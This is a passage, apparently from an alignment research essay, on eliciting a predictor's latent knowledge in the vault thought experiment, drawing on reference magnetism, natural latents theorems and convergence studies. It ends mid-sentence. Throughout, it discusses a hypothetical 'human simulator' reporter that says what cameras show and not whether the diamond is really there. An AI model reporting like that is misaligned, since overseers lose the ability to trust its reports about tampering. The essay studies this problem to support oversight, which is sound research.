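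The vault case is harder, because the content of a state may depend on its surroundings, as it does for the two Oscars. Chalmers suggests that the log could use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water", usually without much loss. But the loss could be serious for the owner, because "the hard, clear stone on the pedestal" fits the mimic and the swapped diamond as well as it fits the original.

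### Contents with no human equivalent

A correct log might also contain entries that nobody can understand. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where life expectancy is falling for unknown reasons. People feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records into an AI system, which finds the crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as examples of it. The factor may be a disease that has no name yet. Or it may cut across categories like "disease" and "violence" so thoroughly that people struggle to tell what kind of thing it is.

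Cappelen and Dever suggest two alternatives for cases where translation fails. One is bridging, or finding a human content that is similar to the alien one or overlaps with it. For example, "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", but it is a serviceable substitute. The other is integration, in which people adopt the machine's concept as their own. They could define "gloobish" as "whatever makes the red light flash", but they would learn nothing from this. They need "gloobish" to take on the content that the light already has, and it is unclear whether they can achieve this by deferring to a machine.

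Cappelen and Dever also think that a machine's states could get their content in an alien way, and they consider an objection. Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth points out that the rock has no beliefs, no conventions and no causal history of using words, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings in a different way, from the position of their quartz crystals. The objection is that if alien sources of content are allowed, this one should be too. Cappelen and Dever answer that a source of content has to make sense of what content does, such as explaining actions and letting us assess them. Similarly, a society without banks could have a recession, but the recession couldn't consist in everyone needing a haircut. This answer seems right, but it helps less as a machine's activities become less like ours, and they concede that it may eventually stop helping.

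The warning is less serious for the vault than it sounds, because the owner only needs to learn whether one familiar claim is true, not what every node means. A variable for some disturbance in the carbon lattice can have no human equivalent and still determine whether the diamond is there. If it does, a bridge from that variable to the claim is enough.

### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that language models inherit reference, also argue from how a model represents words internally. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a language model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in both uses, so nothing inside the model could settle which one is meant. They add that nothing available to a network of this type indicates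 whether its vectors encode words, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network. As with the two cities called Paris, later layers use the surrounding words to tell the uses apart. If the remark about fish counted against networks, it would also count against brains, since a neuron receives only electrical and chemical signals, with no label showing whether they come from the eye or the ear. Reynolds lists other recent replies, including Grindrod's argument that linguistic practice can determine what a model's words mean even if the facts that would determine mental content do not.

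Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn from these outputs. They compare the outputs to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. The trail means nothing, but a passer-by will read it as if someone had written it, and they call the meaning the reader supplies "ersatz". A diamond's owner could read the reporter's answers in the same way. But the ant's trail would be no evidence that the diamond was still there, because it would have been the same after a theft. The reporter's answer is informative only if it depends on a state that tracks the diamond, whether or not the answer has a meaning of its own.

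## Whether some referents are more natural candidates than others

A state that tracked diamonds throughout training also tracked every property that coincided with being a diamond, and some of those properties are bizarre. One example is being "diamass", which means being a diamond while someone is testing it or being glass while nobody is. Every diamond people have tested was diamass at the time, so the tests can't show that "diamond" means diamond rather than diamass. Suppose a thief leaves glass on the pedestal every night and puts the diamond back before each inspection. A reporter that took "diamond" to mean diamass would report that a diamond had been there all along, and it would report a theft on nights when the diamond stayed on the pedestal.

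Reference magnetism is the view that when people's use of a word fits several candidate referents, the word refers to the most natural one. Diamonds have something real in common and diamass things don't, so "diamond" refers to diamonds.

### Lewis's two measures

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses "property" for any class of things, however unrelated, so any two things share infinitely many properties, and sharing one doesn't make them alike. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. He thinks physics discovers the most natural ones, such as mass and charge.

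Most words refer to properties that are less than perfectly natural, so naturalness has to come in degrees. Lewis allows that these degrees may be basic, with nothing further to explain why some classes are more natural than others. In 1984, he suggested measuring a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Cats and puddles need long definitions, but a random assortment of objects needs a far longer one. He ranks the class of silver things above metal things, then green things, then "grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue after it. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz quotes a letter in which Lewis says that he had assumed something like this measure but left it out because he had no theory of what makes a definition simple.

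Williams (2011) shows in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* why basic degrees are hard to apply to a whole language. Three dictionaries, A, B and C, might fit people's use of "rock", "tree" and "human" equally well. For "rock", A's meaning is the most natural, then B's, then C's. For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. A then beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no dictionary is the most natural overall. Lengths avoid this problem because we can add them up.

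On either measure, a concept refers by default to the more natural candidate. Lewis discusses Kripke's example of "quaddition", which matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 for large enough ones. Someone who has only added small numbers has done nothing to rule out quaddition, but Lewis says they still mean addition, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". To mean quaddition, they would have to do something extra, such as deciding to tease philosophers. Similarly, "diamass" refers to diamass here only because of an explicit definition.

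The same default could settle what Newton's word "mass" referred to, which Field left divided between two quantities. Williams reports that physicists now find rest mass the more interesting of the two. If we want to say that Newton was talking about rest mass all along, we need some reason to choose it over the other quantity.

Individual things can be more or less natural as well. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's boundaries but not at the chunk's. By this test, the rebuilt stone is a better referent for "Grandmother's diamond" than the original atoms, which are now scattered. But naturalness doesn't distinguish between the two stones in the swap. Lewis also concedes that Quine's rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are hardly less natural than rabbits.

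### Scoring three candidates

Williams reads Lewis as adding up the lengths for all the words in a language and trading the total off against fit with people's use. For a single word, we can write the score of a candidate c as:

Score(c) = Fit(c) − λ × Length(c)

People have tested 100 objects, and Fit(c) is the number that c classifies as they do. Length(c) is the number of basic terms in c's shortest definition, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose none of the tested objects was a convincing fake, so all three candidates below fit perfectly. The lengths are invented, and real ones would be much greater.

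| Candidate | Fit | Length in physics | Score | Length in the predictor's variables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 100 | 10 | **95** | 40 | 80 |
| Looks like a diamond to these people | 100 | 60 | 70 | 2 | **99** |
| Diamass | 100 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 65 |

In physics, a diamond is a fairly simple arrangement of carbon atoms, while a definition of what looks like a diamond to certain people has to describe their eyes and brains. But this predictor has learned to forecast footage and people's reactions to it. It has a variable very close to "these people would take this for a diamond" and none that corresponds to a carbon lattice. When both definitions are written in the predictor's variables, the simpler one is what looks like a diamond to those people, which is the meaning a human simulator would use.

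If a predictor's training had given it a separate variable for the stone, the length of "diamond" could fall to 1, for a score of 99.5, and diamond would win in both vocabularies.

The penalty can also outweigh people's mistakes. If ten of the tested objects were glass fakes that people wrongly accepted, the fit of "diamond" would drop to 90, but in physics it would still win by 85 to 70. The shortest definition doesn't always win, however. "Carbon" might have a length of only 4, but if 30 of the tested objects were lumps of graphite, which people refused to call diamonds, its score would be 68. Lewis accepts that the right size for the penalty is vague, which is one source of the moderate indeterminacy he allows.

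### Whose vocabulary counts

Diamass came last in both vocabularies, but we could choose one in which it comes first. Let "glamond" mean glass while someone is testing it and diamond otherwise. If "diamass" and "glamond" are basic terms, diamass has a length of 1, and "diamond" is the word that needs an extra condition, because a diamond is something that is diamass while someone is testing it and glamond otherwise. Nelson Goodman used "grue" and its partner "bleen" to make the same point, that how simple a description is depends on the language we start from.

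Lewis faced the same problem in his theory of laws of nature, which says that the laws belong to the theory that best combines simplicity and information. We can make any theory trivially simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the theory is true, since the whole theory is then "everything is F". Lewis therefore requires a theory's basic terms to refer to perfectly natural properties. On his view, the right-hand side of the table uses the wrong vocabulary.

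This answer works only if nature favours one vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, sceptics think that the idea mistakes human concerns and purposes for differences in the world. Someone who agrees could measure length in a human language instead. Williams considers using English and finds several problems, including that the choice of English over French looks arbitrary. If French speakers applied "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the English vocabulary would also favour the wrong colour as the referent of "vert". "Diamond" has a length of 1 in English, but that helps a translator for the vault only if we already know what the English word refers to.

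### When the right definition is too long

Owners also ask whether the diamond is safe and whether they still own it. Lewis lists "owned by Fred" with "grue" among the things that a sparse theory of universals would reject. A definition of ownership in terms of physics would have to cover people, promises and courts.

A long definition is harmless if every rival is longer, so "owned" still beats "owned while someone is checking". But it can lose to a simpler property that fits nearly as well. Suppose "safe" has a length of 400 and fits all 100 tested cases, while "the vault door is shut" has a length of 100 and fits 90. With λ at 0.5, "safe" scores −100 and the door scores 40, so a vault with a shut door and a thief inside would count as safe. Avoiding this requires λ to be below about 0.03. But with the ten mislabelled fakes, "diamond" beats "looks like a diamond" only if λ is above 0.2,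 so with these lengths no single value of λ works for both words.

Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that if ordinary meanings have long definitions, a preference for shorter definitions could select an absurd interpretation. If everything that people consider too obvious to question could be true together in a world with exactly a million things, then by the theorem that Putnam used, some interpretation makes all of it true with the numbers from 0 to 999,999 as the "things". We can write this interpretation down by listing the numbers that each word applies to. For 10,000 simple predicates, the lists contain at most 10 billion entries. If the ordinary meanings take more than about a million symbols each to define in physics, the lists are shorter, so "diamond" refers to a set of numbers.

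Each added layer of physics lengthens the ordinary definitions but not the lists. Williams imagines worlds just like ours down to the quarks, except that their quarks are made of smaller particles, which are made of still smaller ones, and so on. With enough layers, people in such a world would be talking about numbers, though their lives would look no different. Nobody knows whether our own world has that many layers.

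One remedy is to count some properties in chemistry and biology as perfectly natural, so that definitions don't have to start from the smallest particles. Williams considers this a large metaphysical commitment for a theory of meaning, and doubts that it would help much with artefacts or ethical terms. Another remedy is to require more of an interpretation than making accepted sentences true. That seems the better option for the vault, because sets of numbers don't reflect light into a camera. If an interpretation has to respect causal contact, the arithmetical one fails whatever its length, but it is then excluded by causal contact rather than by naturalness.

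In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne suggest making disputes about natural properties more productive by listing the roles Lewis gives these properties and asking how many a single ranking could fill. On Lewis's view, everything depends on the perfectly natural properties, which are independent of one another. Scientists discover them by experiment, perfect duplicates share them, and the laws of nature follow from something that can be stated simply in terms of them. A ranking that fits one role may not fit another. For example, if every science is an equally good guide to naturalness, the natural properties are less likely to be independent, but a ranking that included chemical properties would make "diamond" easier to define.

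A translator needs naturalness for only one of these jobs, so it could use a ranking that is useless for stating laws. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* goes further and tries to rebuild Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, without perfectly natural properties.

### Did Lewis believe it?

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held the view that made him famous among theorists of reference, that naturalness directly helps fix what words refer to. In his 1984 paper, Lewis discusses the problem on Putnam's terms, but says it would be better to start with people's attitudes. In nearly everything else he wrote on language, he says that sentences get their meaning from conventions, which depend on what speakers believe and intend. On Schwarz's reading, naturalness helps fix what people think, and affects what their words mean only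 indirectly.

Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, takes the 1984 theory to be Lewis's own view. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride do too, citing Lewis's letters. Schwarz finds the letters unconvincing but admits that a footnote in a later paper counts against his own reading. In that footnote, Lewis says that some things are by nature more eligible "to be referents or objects of thought".

Schwarz doubts that we need naturalness at all. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. Her behaviour fits a desire for mushroom soup, but it also fits a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis would reject the second interpretation because the property is so unnatural. Schwarz thinks it may be enough that people don't generally want such things, just as owners don't generally want stones that are diamonds only during inspections.

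### What a simple learner would find

Reference magnetism is a claim about what makes a translation correct, which is separate from whether a learner biased towards simple functions will find that translation. Such a learner might find the right reporter even if causal history, rather than naturalness, fixes what "diamond" refers to. Training could also go wrong even if naturalness does fix it, because the learner's bias would apply to functions of the predictor's variables, while Lewis's measure applies to definitions in the terms of physics. In the table, a learner that minimised length in the predictor's variables would learn "looks like a diamond to these people".

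Such a bias should help against diamass, which needs an extra condition in either of the table's vocabularies. But the human simulator applies the same rule everywhere, including in untested cases, and ARC's Game of Life example suggests that this rule may be the simplest available.

### Interpreting people as sensible

Schwarz's answer about the soup relies on a principle of charity, a rule for choosing the interpretation that makes most sense of a person. The crudest rule is to make as many of the person's beliefs true as possible, which gives the wrong result in the screen case. Lewis prefers to attribute the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life, including false beliefs if the circumstances were deceptive. His rule correctly gives the owner a reasonable but false belief that the diamond is on the pedestal. Lewis builds naturalness into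 this rule, since he counts it as reasonable to expect emeralds to be green and unreasonable to expect them to be grue.

*Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas 2023) compares two more recent rules. Williams's later work chooses the interpretation that makes a person most rational, while Timothy Williamson chooses the one on which the person knows most. Williamson's rule, knowledge maximization, can exclude diamass without measuring naturalness. The owner believes a diamond is on the pedestal at night, when nobody is testing it. If "diamond" meant diamass, this belief would be false on every ordinary night, and the owner would know less.

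The candidate "looks like a diamond" is harder to exclude. In the glass copy case, the owner can see that the object looks like a diamond, so this reading turns the false belief that it is a diamond into knowledge. But the owner also believes that all diamonds are made of carbon and can scratch sapphire, and this reading makes those beliefs false, because glass copies look like diamonds too. Choosing between the readings requires deciding how many true general beliefs outweigh fifty years of beliefs formed by looking at the copy, which is the problem of weights again.

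Siantonas's own rule is to choose the interpretation on which a person has the best dispositions to know. A traveller who reads the station's timetable boards has a good disposition of this kind, even if the boards are occasionally wrong. By the same reasoning, a long run of deception needn't change what the owner means. But the rule may favour cautious interpretations, because looking at a monitor is a good way to find out whether a diamond is there and an even better way to find out whether something there looks like one.

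These rules could apply to the predictor as well as to its owner. Cappelen and Dever propose a version of knowledge maximization to guide theories of what AI systems' states mean. Chalmers takes as his model Lewis's "radical interpretation", in which an interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and works out what he believes and desires. Donald Davidson's version allowed only facts about behaviour. Lewis's version suits a network well because researchers can read all of its weights. But a rule that simply maximised the predictor's knowledge could interpret a variable that tracks the stone as being about the picture, because a predictor trained on footage has more information about footage than about stones.

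## When two world models must share a variable

Naturalness and charity are both ways to choose between rival candidates for what "diamond" refers to. The choice may be easier than it looks if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right that different learners in the same environment tend to form the same concepts. An owner and a predictor that watch the same vault would then each have a variable for the diamond, and translation would only have to match the two variables. Unlike reference magnetism, the hypothesis is about which concepts learners form, so researchers can test it in experiments and, under some assumptions, prove it.

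*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) supports the idea with an argument about children, who often learn a word from just one or a few examples. If a child's view consisted of a million bits, and a word could stand for any yes-or-no function of them, the child would need 2^1,000,000 bits of evidence to single out one function, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. So children must have a short list of candidates before they hear the word. Since people mostly understand one another, their lists must be similar.

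The same post describes an experiment in which a clustering algorithm sorted about 150 irises twice, from different starting points, using four measurements of each flower. Each run's cluster labels had an entropy of 1.57 bits, and someone who knew a flower's label from one run had only 0.22 bits of uncertainty left about its label from the other. The two runs therefore found nearly the same clusters. But they shared an algorithm, a dataset and a choice of measurements, whereas a person and a predictor may share none of these.

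### The two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be certain that its latent variable matches another agent's. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the feeds from two cameras. Their models assign the same probability to every combination of readings, but may use completely different latent variables to explain them. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

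The answer depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent of each other given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Under mediation, someone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about one observable from the other. ARC's glider roughly satisfies this condition for the two sensors, because its passage explains why they fire together. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation, since a good model should explain how the observables are connected.

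A latent satisfies redundancy if each observable is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), which means that H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. If we measure any one chunk, we get a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. If we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from the exact state of those in a distant chunk, so mediation nearly holds too.

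### Why one latent determines the other

The main theorem is called "mediator determines redund", where a redund is a latent that satisfies redundancy. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. An informal proof takes four steps:

1. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Since f₁(X₁) depends only on X₁, and f₂(X₂) depends only on X₂, they are independent too.
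3. By redundancy, both of them equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself. That is possible only if Λ′ has a single fixed value.
4. Each value of Λ therefore goes with exactly one value of Λ′.

If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy. Bob's satisfies mediation by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell note that X₁ itself satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Bob's latent could therefore be X₁, or equally X₂, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each observable alone, which is redundancy. Given the set-up, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

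The theorem also allows for errors. Let ε_med be the mediation error of Bob's latent, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains when only one observable is known. Bob's latent then determines Alice's to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

In a worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The second batch nearly always reveals the first batch's median, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

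This version covers only latents that the observables nearly determine, but a latent in a probabilistic model may also contain random noise of its own. Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if a noisy latent is approximately natural, some function of the observables is too, with a total error at most a constant times the latent's. The constant was first 1,771, and contributors soon reduced it to 96. Even at 96, if the latent's total error is 0.01 bits, the function's is only guaranteed to be below about 1 bit, which is no help with a yes-or-no question. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is around 2, which would make the result useful.

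### Two cameras in the vault

Suppose the diamond is present in half of all runs, and each of two cameras reports whether it is there, with independent errors in 1% of runs. Let Λ be the diamond's presence. Mediation is exact because the errors are independent. The redundancy error for either camera is:

H(Λ|Xᵢ) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

So if the predictor's latent variables fully explain why the cameras agree, they leave at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. This is encouraging for the owner, because the latent variables would contain that information even if the predictor described the vault in terms of quantum fields.

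However, the latent is only approximately natural. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows that 1% noise rules out an exact natural latent. The cameras can produce any combination of readings, so no informative function of one feed is certain to match a function of the other. The post also presents a 1975 result by Wyner, which implies that in a case like this the hidden bit is the simplest variable that fully explains the agreement between the feeds. The diamond's presence has 0.98 bits of information about the two feeds, while the first feed would have 1 bit if used as the latent. The diamond's presence is therefore a simpler latent than the camera image, but only by 0.02 bits.

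A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), derives a rule that holds for any latent and any two observables. Take what the second camera would add about Λ for someone who has seen the first, and what the first would add for someone who has seen the second. Together they come to:

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + mediation error

For the two cameras, this is 0.98 − 0.86 + 0, or about 0.12 bits, so each camera would add 0.06 bits. The remaining 0.02 or so of the original 0.081 bits is uncertainty that persists even when the owner has both feeds.

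The same post also considers continuous measurements that follow a bell curve. As two views of this kind become more alike, the part of the best full explanation that a single view can't determine grows towards half a bit, and it falls to zero only when the views are identical. The exact bias of a die behaves similarly. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, Bob's rolls double Alice's sample, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long her own run was. A yes-or-no fact such as the diamond's presence avoids this problem, because a good camera can determine it almost completely.

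### Thefts that fool every camera

In one run out of 10,000, a thief takes the diamond and sets things up so that every camera shows a diamond anyway. Ignore random errors for the moment. Each camera is then right about the diamond in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, so the redundancy error is at most:

−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits

This is about a fiftieth of the error in the previous example, yet the cameras miss every one of these thefts. In a million runs, an owner who relied on the cameras would wrongly believe 100 times that the diamond was safe. The error is small because entropy is an average over all runs, so a rare failure hardly affects it, however bad. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the same average to define when one variable approximately determines another.

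The variable "the cameras show a diamond" has no error, because we can read it off either feed and it explains all the agreement between them. So the picture is the exact natural latent here, and the diamond's presence only approximates it. If we put the 1% random errors back, the picture still does better on both conditions, by less than a thousandth of a bit on each. Wyner's result now also supports choosing the picture, since what the cameras are being shown is the simplest full explanation of their agreement.

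The proof of the converse shows why this happens. Alice's guarantee has to cover every latent Bob is allowed to use, including X₁, the camera image. If Bob uses X₁, the function that translates his latent into Alice's is f₁, which infers from the image whether the diamond is there, as a human simulator does. A natural latent is by construction readable from each observable, so it can't capture a theft that leaves no trace in the observables.

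The theorem is therefore not a standard of correct translation for the vault, because it treats "the diamond is present" and "the cameras show a diamond" as the same variable up to a small error, and the cases that make up that error are exactly those in which the owner needs to tell the two apart. The theorem does establish a weaker but useful result. If a human concept is natural over observables that the machine predicts as people do, and the machine's latents explain how those observables are connected, then the machine's model contains the concept, however alien its ontology.

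*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests using this in interpretability by looking for activations that mediate between two observables and can be estimated from either one. By the theorem, these activations would match Alice's concept. If the observables were two camera feeds of the vault, the search would tend to find the picture.

### Richer observables

Adding a third camera makes it less likely that all the cameras are wrong by chance. If each camera is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, two cameras are both wrong in one run out of 10,000, and three are all wrong in one out of a million. The third camera doesn't reduce thefts that fool every camera, which still happen in one run out of 10,000.

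A different kind of observable would help more. Suppose X₁ is a camera feed and X₂ is the result of testing whether the object on the pedestal can scratch sapphire. The two agree in ordinary runs but disagree after a thief leaves a glass copy, so the owner at least gets a warning.

The observables can be parts of the world at different places or times instead of sensor readings, and Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them that way. In the gas example, they are the microscopic states of different chunks of gas. We could also take two pieces from the inside of the object on the pedestal. We could tell from either piece whether the object is a carbon lattice. If it is, we would learn little about the vibrations of the atoms in one piece from those in a distant piece. The lattice would then be part of an approximate natural latent, and neither glass nor a swarm of tiny machines has that lattice.

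| Case | Two cameras | Camera and scratch test | Two pieces of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | Diamond | The readings conflict | No object |
| The glass copy | Diamond | The readings conflict | Not a diamond |
| The swap | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| The rebuild | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| The mimic | Diamond | Diamond | Not a diamond |

All three columns are about the kind of object. For the individual stone, we could use its states on Monday and Friday as the observables. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which part of the state lasts a long time while the rest gets scrambled, and expect the lasting part to be a natural latent between the earlier and later states. In a diamond, the pattern of flaws lasts from Monday to Friday, while the heat vibrations don't. This gives "still" a fairly precise meaning. It doesn't help with the swap, though, because a second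 diamond of identical structure has the same flaws.

These richer observables are a problem because the theorem requires the owner and the predictor to agree about them. A jeweller from before atomic chemistry had no beliefs about how the atoms inside a stone were arranged, so there was nothing for a predictor to agree with. The cameras raise a milder version of the problem, because a predictor that models hacking will give different probabilities from an owner who has never thought about it.

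Even a small disagreement between two agents can give them very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two agents and a channel that takes in a million bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and the other is nearly certain that the output and input are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so only about 50 bits of evidence separate them, which is little compared with a million. Yet the whole million-bit message is an approximate natural latent for the agent who expects a copy, while an empty variable is one for the other agent, each with an error of around a billionth of a bit.

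Commenters on the post doubted that realistic agents would differ in this way, since people and AI systems learn from much the same world. This objection is fair for concepts like "chair" but less convincing for tampering, where an owner may be nearly certain that the cameras are accurate and the predictor may have good evidence that they are not. The post also constructs a different latent that is less sensitive to such differences, but its guarantee weakens as the number of observables grows.

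### Whether networks converge in practice

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. For their main test, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to an image network and the captions to a language model. They then counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image network.

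Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more items to choose neighbours from. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce, but more than 99% of the neighbours differed. In a small collection, both networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image network might match a photo of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photo's caption with another about the same model of car.

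*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because with more items, the ten nearest neighbours are all much closer. That is true, and Koepke and colleagues also treat the larger test as a finer one. The overlap stayed stable when they set the neighbourhood at 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection. It also stayed high, even in the finer test, when they compared networks trained on the same kind of data. They conclude that image and language networks share broad categories but arrange items differently within each category.

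Some of the earlier evidence for convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that on common measures, wider networks look more similar even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks do too, because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what score unrelated representations would get. This removed most of the evidence for overall convergence, although networks were still similar in which items they place close together. Koepke and colleagues think this remaining similarity, measured on only about a thousand items, is the same overlap in broad categories.

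Averages can also hide disagreement about individual items. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) points out that earlier work measured convergence over groups of stimuli. It introduces a measure for single images and uses it to select images that raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models. Models might well disagree about a convincing fake.

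Ziyin and Chuang prove convergence for deep linear networks, a simple type of network that only multiplies its inputs by matrices. If two such networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, all their layers end up with the same representation up to a rotation, even if the networks differ in size and training data. But most solutions with the lowest possible loss don't have this property, so the convergence comes from the training method and not just from the need to predict well. The proof also suggests at least six ways convergence can fail.

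### Whether networks converge with people

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 67 open language models descriptions of concepts, asked for the matching word, and compared how the models arranged the concepts internally. Models that got more than 70% of the words right had similar arrangements, while those below 50% differed from one another.

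The arrangement in one of the better models, LLaMA3-70B, also resembled human judgements. Its similarities between pairs of words correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings, compared with 0.464 for an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. In another test, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's similarities predicted their choice 52% of the time, against 43% for the older method and 33% for guessing. The model had learned only from text, so this is good evidence that text alone can teach a network much of how people group ordinary things.

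This doesn't tell the owner what a model's concept of a diamond covers. A model could, like people, represent diamonds as more similar to rubies than to bricks and still classify a glass copy as a diamond. The difference between a real diamond and a good fake is a difference within a category, and Koepke and colleagues found little agreement between image and language networks at that level. Xu and colleagues tested everyday concepts, with no objects designed to pass for something else. A more relevant experiment would include fakes and staged thefts, and check whether networks and informed people classify them the same way.

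## What people would have seen with better observation

An owner who mistakes a glass copy for a diamond may have a good concept of a diamond but not have looked closely enough. This suggests a standard that keeps people's concepts and reasoning the same and changes only what they observe. By this standard, "the diamond is there" is true if and only if people would have concluded that it was there if they had looked properly.

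Judging answers by what people would say with better observation is attractive because it seems to avoid the need to map quantum fields onto diamonds. A human simulator computes HumanAnswer(q, ω), the answer people would give to a question q after seeing the footage ω. The new standard applies the same function to better footage, so a reporter would only have to predict what another instrument would show and what people would conclude from it. But it is difficult to define better observation without already knowing what is on the pedestal.

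### An older theory about doorknobs

Philosophers once proposed something similar for material objects in general. Their view, phenomenalism, holds that all statements about material objects are really statements about the experiences people have or would have. MacKenzie (1978), in *Analysing with Subjunctives*, describes how someone might claim that "there are mountains on the other side of the moon" means that an observer there would have certain experiences. According to the encyclopedia entry *Phenomenalism*, arguments from illusion and similar arguments had persuaded most philosophers that people are directly aware only of private sensations, which made it hard to say what material objects are. A related view, verificationism, equates a statement's meaning with the experiences that would confirm it.

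C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher not to be confused with David Lewis, worked out a detailed version in 1946. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains, he held that a statement about an object is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of conditionals of this form:

(S & A) → (h)E

S is what someone experiences now, A is the experience of doing something, E is the experience that follows, and (h) means "in all probability". One of the conditionals for a diamond might be that if I seem to see a clear stone and seem to draw it across a piece of sapphire, then in all probability I will seem to see a scratch. C. I. Lewis later called himself a sort of realist and allowed that objects may have properties nobody could ever discover. He didn't conclude that objects are just collections of experiences.

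Roderick Chisholm objected in 1948 that no such conditional follows from a statement about an object. If a statement entails something, it still does when we add any further statement consistent with it. "There is a doorknob in front of me" is supposed to entail that if I seem to reach out and grasp it, I will probably seem to feel something hard and round. But if we add that my fingers are permanently numb, the doorknob is still there and the conditional is false.

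C. I. Lewis replied that Chisholm's rule doesn't apply to probabilities. Feeling something hard and round can be likely given the doorknob, but unlikely given the doorknob and numb fingers. This is true, but he had claimed that the doorknob's presence guarantees a conditional about what a person would feel, and that conditional is false for someone with numb fingers. Quine concluded that only whole sets of statements about objects, not single statements, have consequences for experience.

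The same is true in the vault. "The diamond is there" implies nothing about what the owner will see on the monitor unless the camera works, its signal reaches the monitor and the owner can see. C. I. Lewis wanted to describe such conditions as experiences too, such as the appearance of daylight or a feeling of being clear-headed. But a thief who can fake a diamond can presumably fake daylight. "Looked properly" therefore has to refer to facts about objects, for example that the camera is pointing at the pedestal and not at a screen. This is a serious problem for a phenomenalist, who wanted to explain all objects in terms of experience, but a smaller one for a translator, who might define "diamond" using "working camera", as long as someone can find working cameras in the predictor's model.

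### Three ways to look again

Let q be "Is the owner's diamond on the pedestal?" and let ω be the footage from the existing camera. "Looked properly" could mean at least three things:

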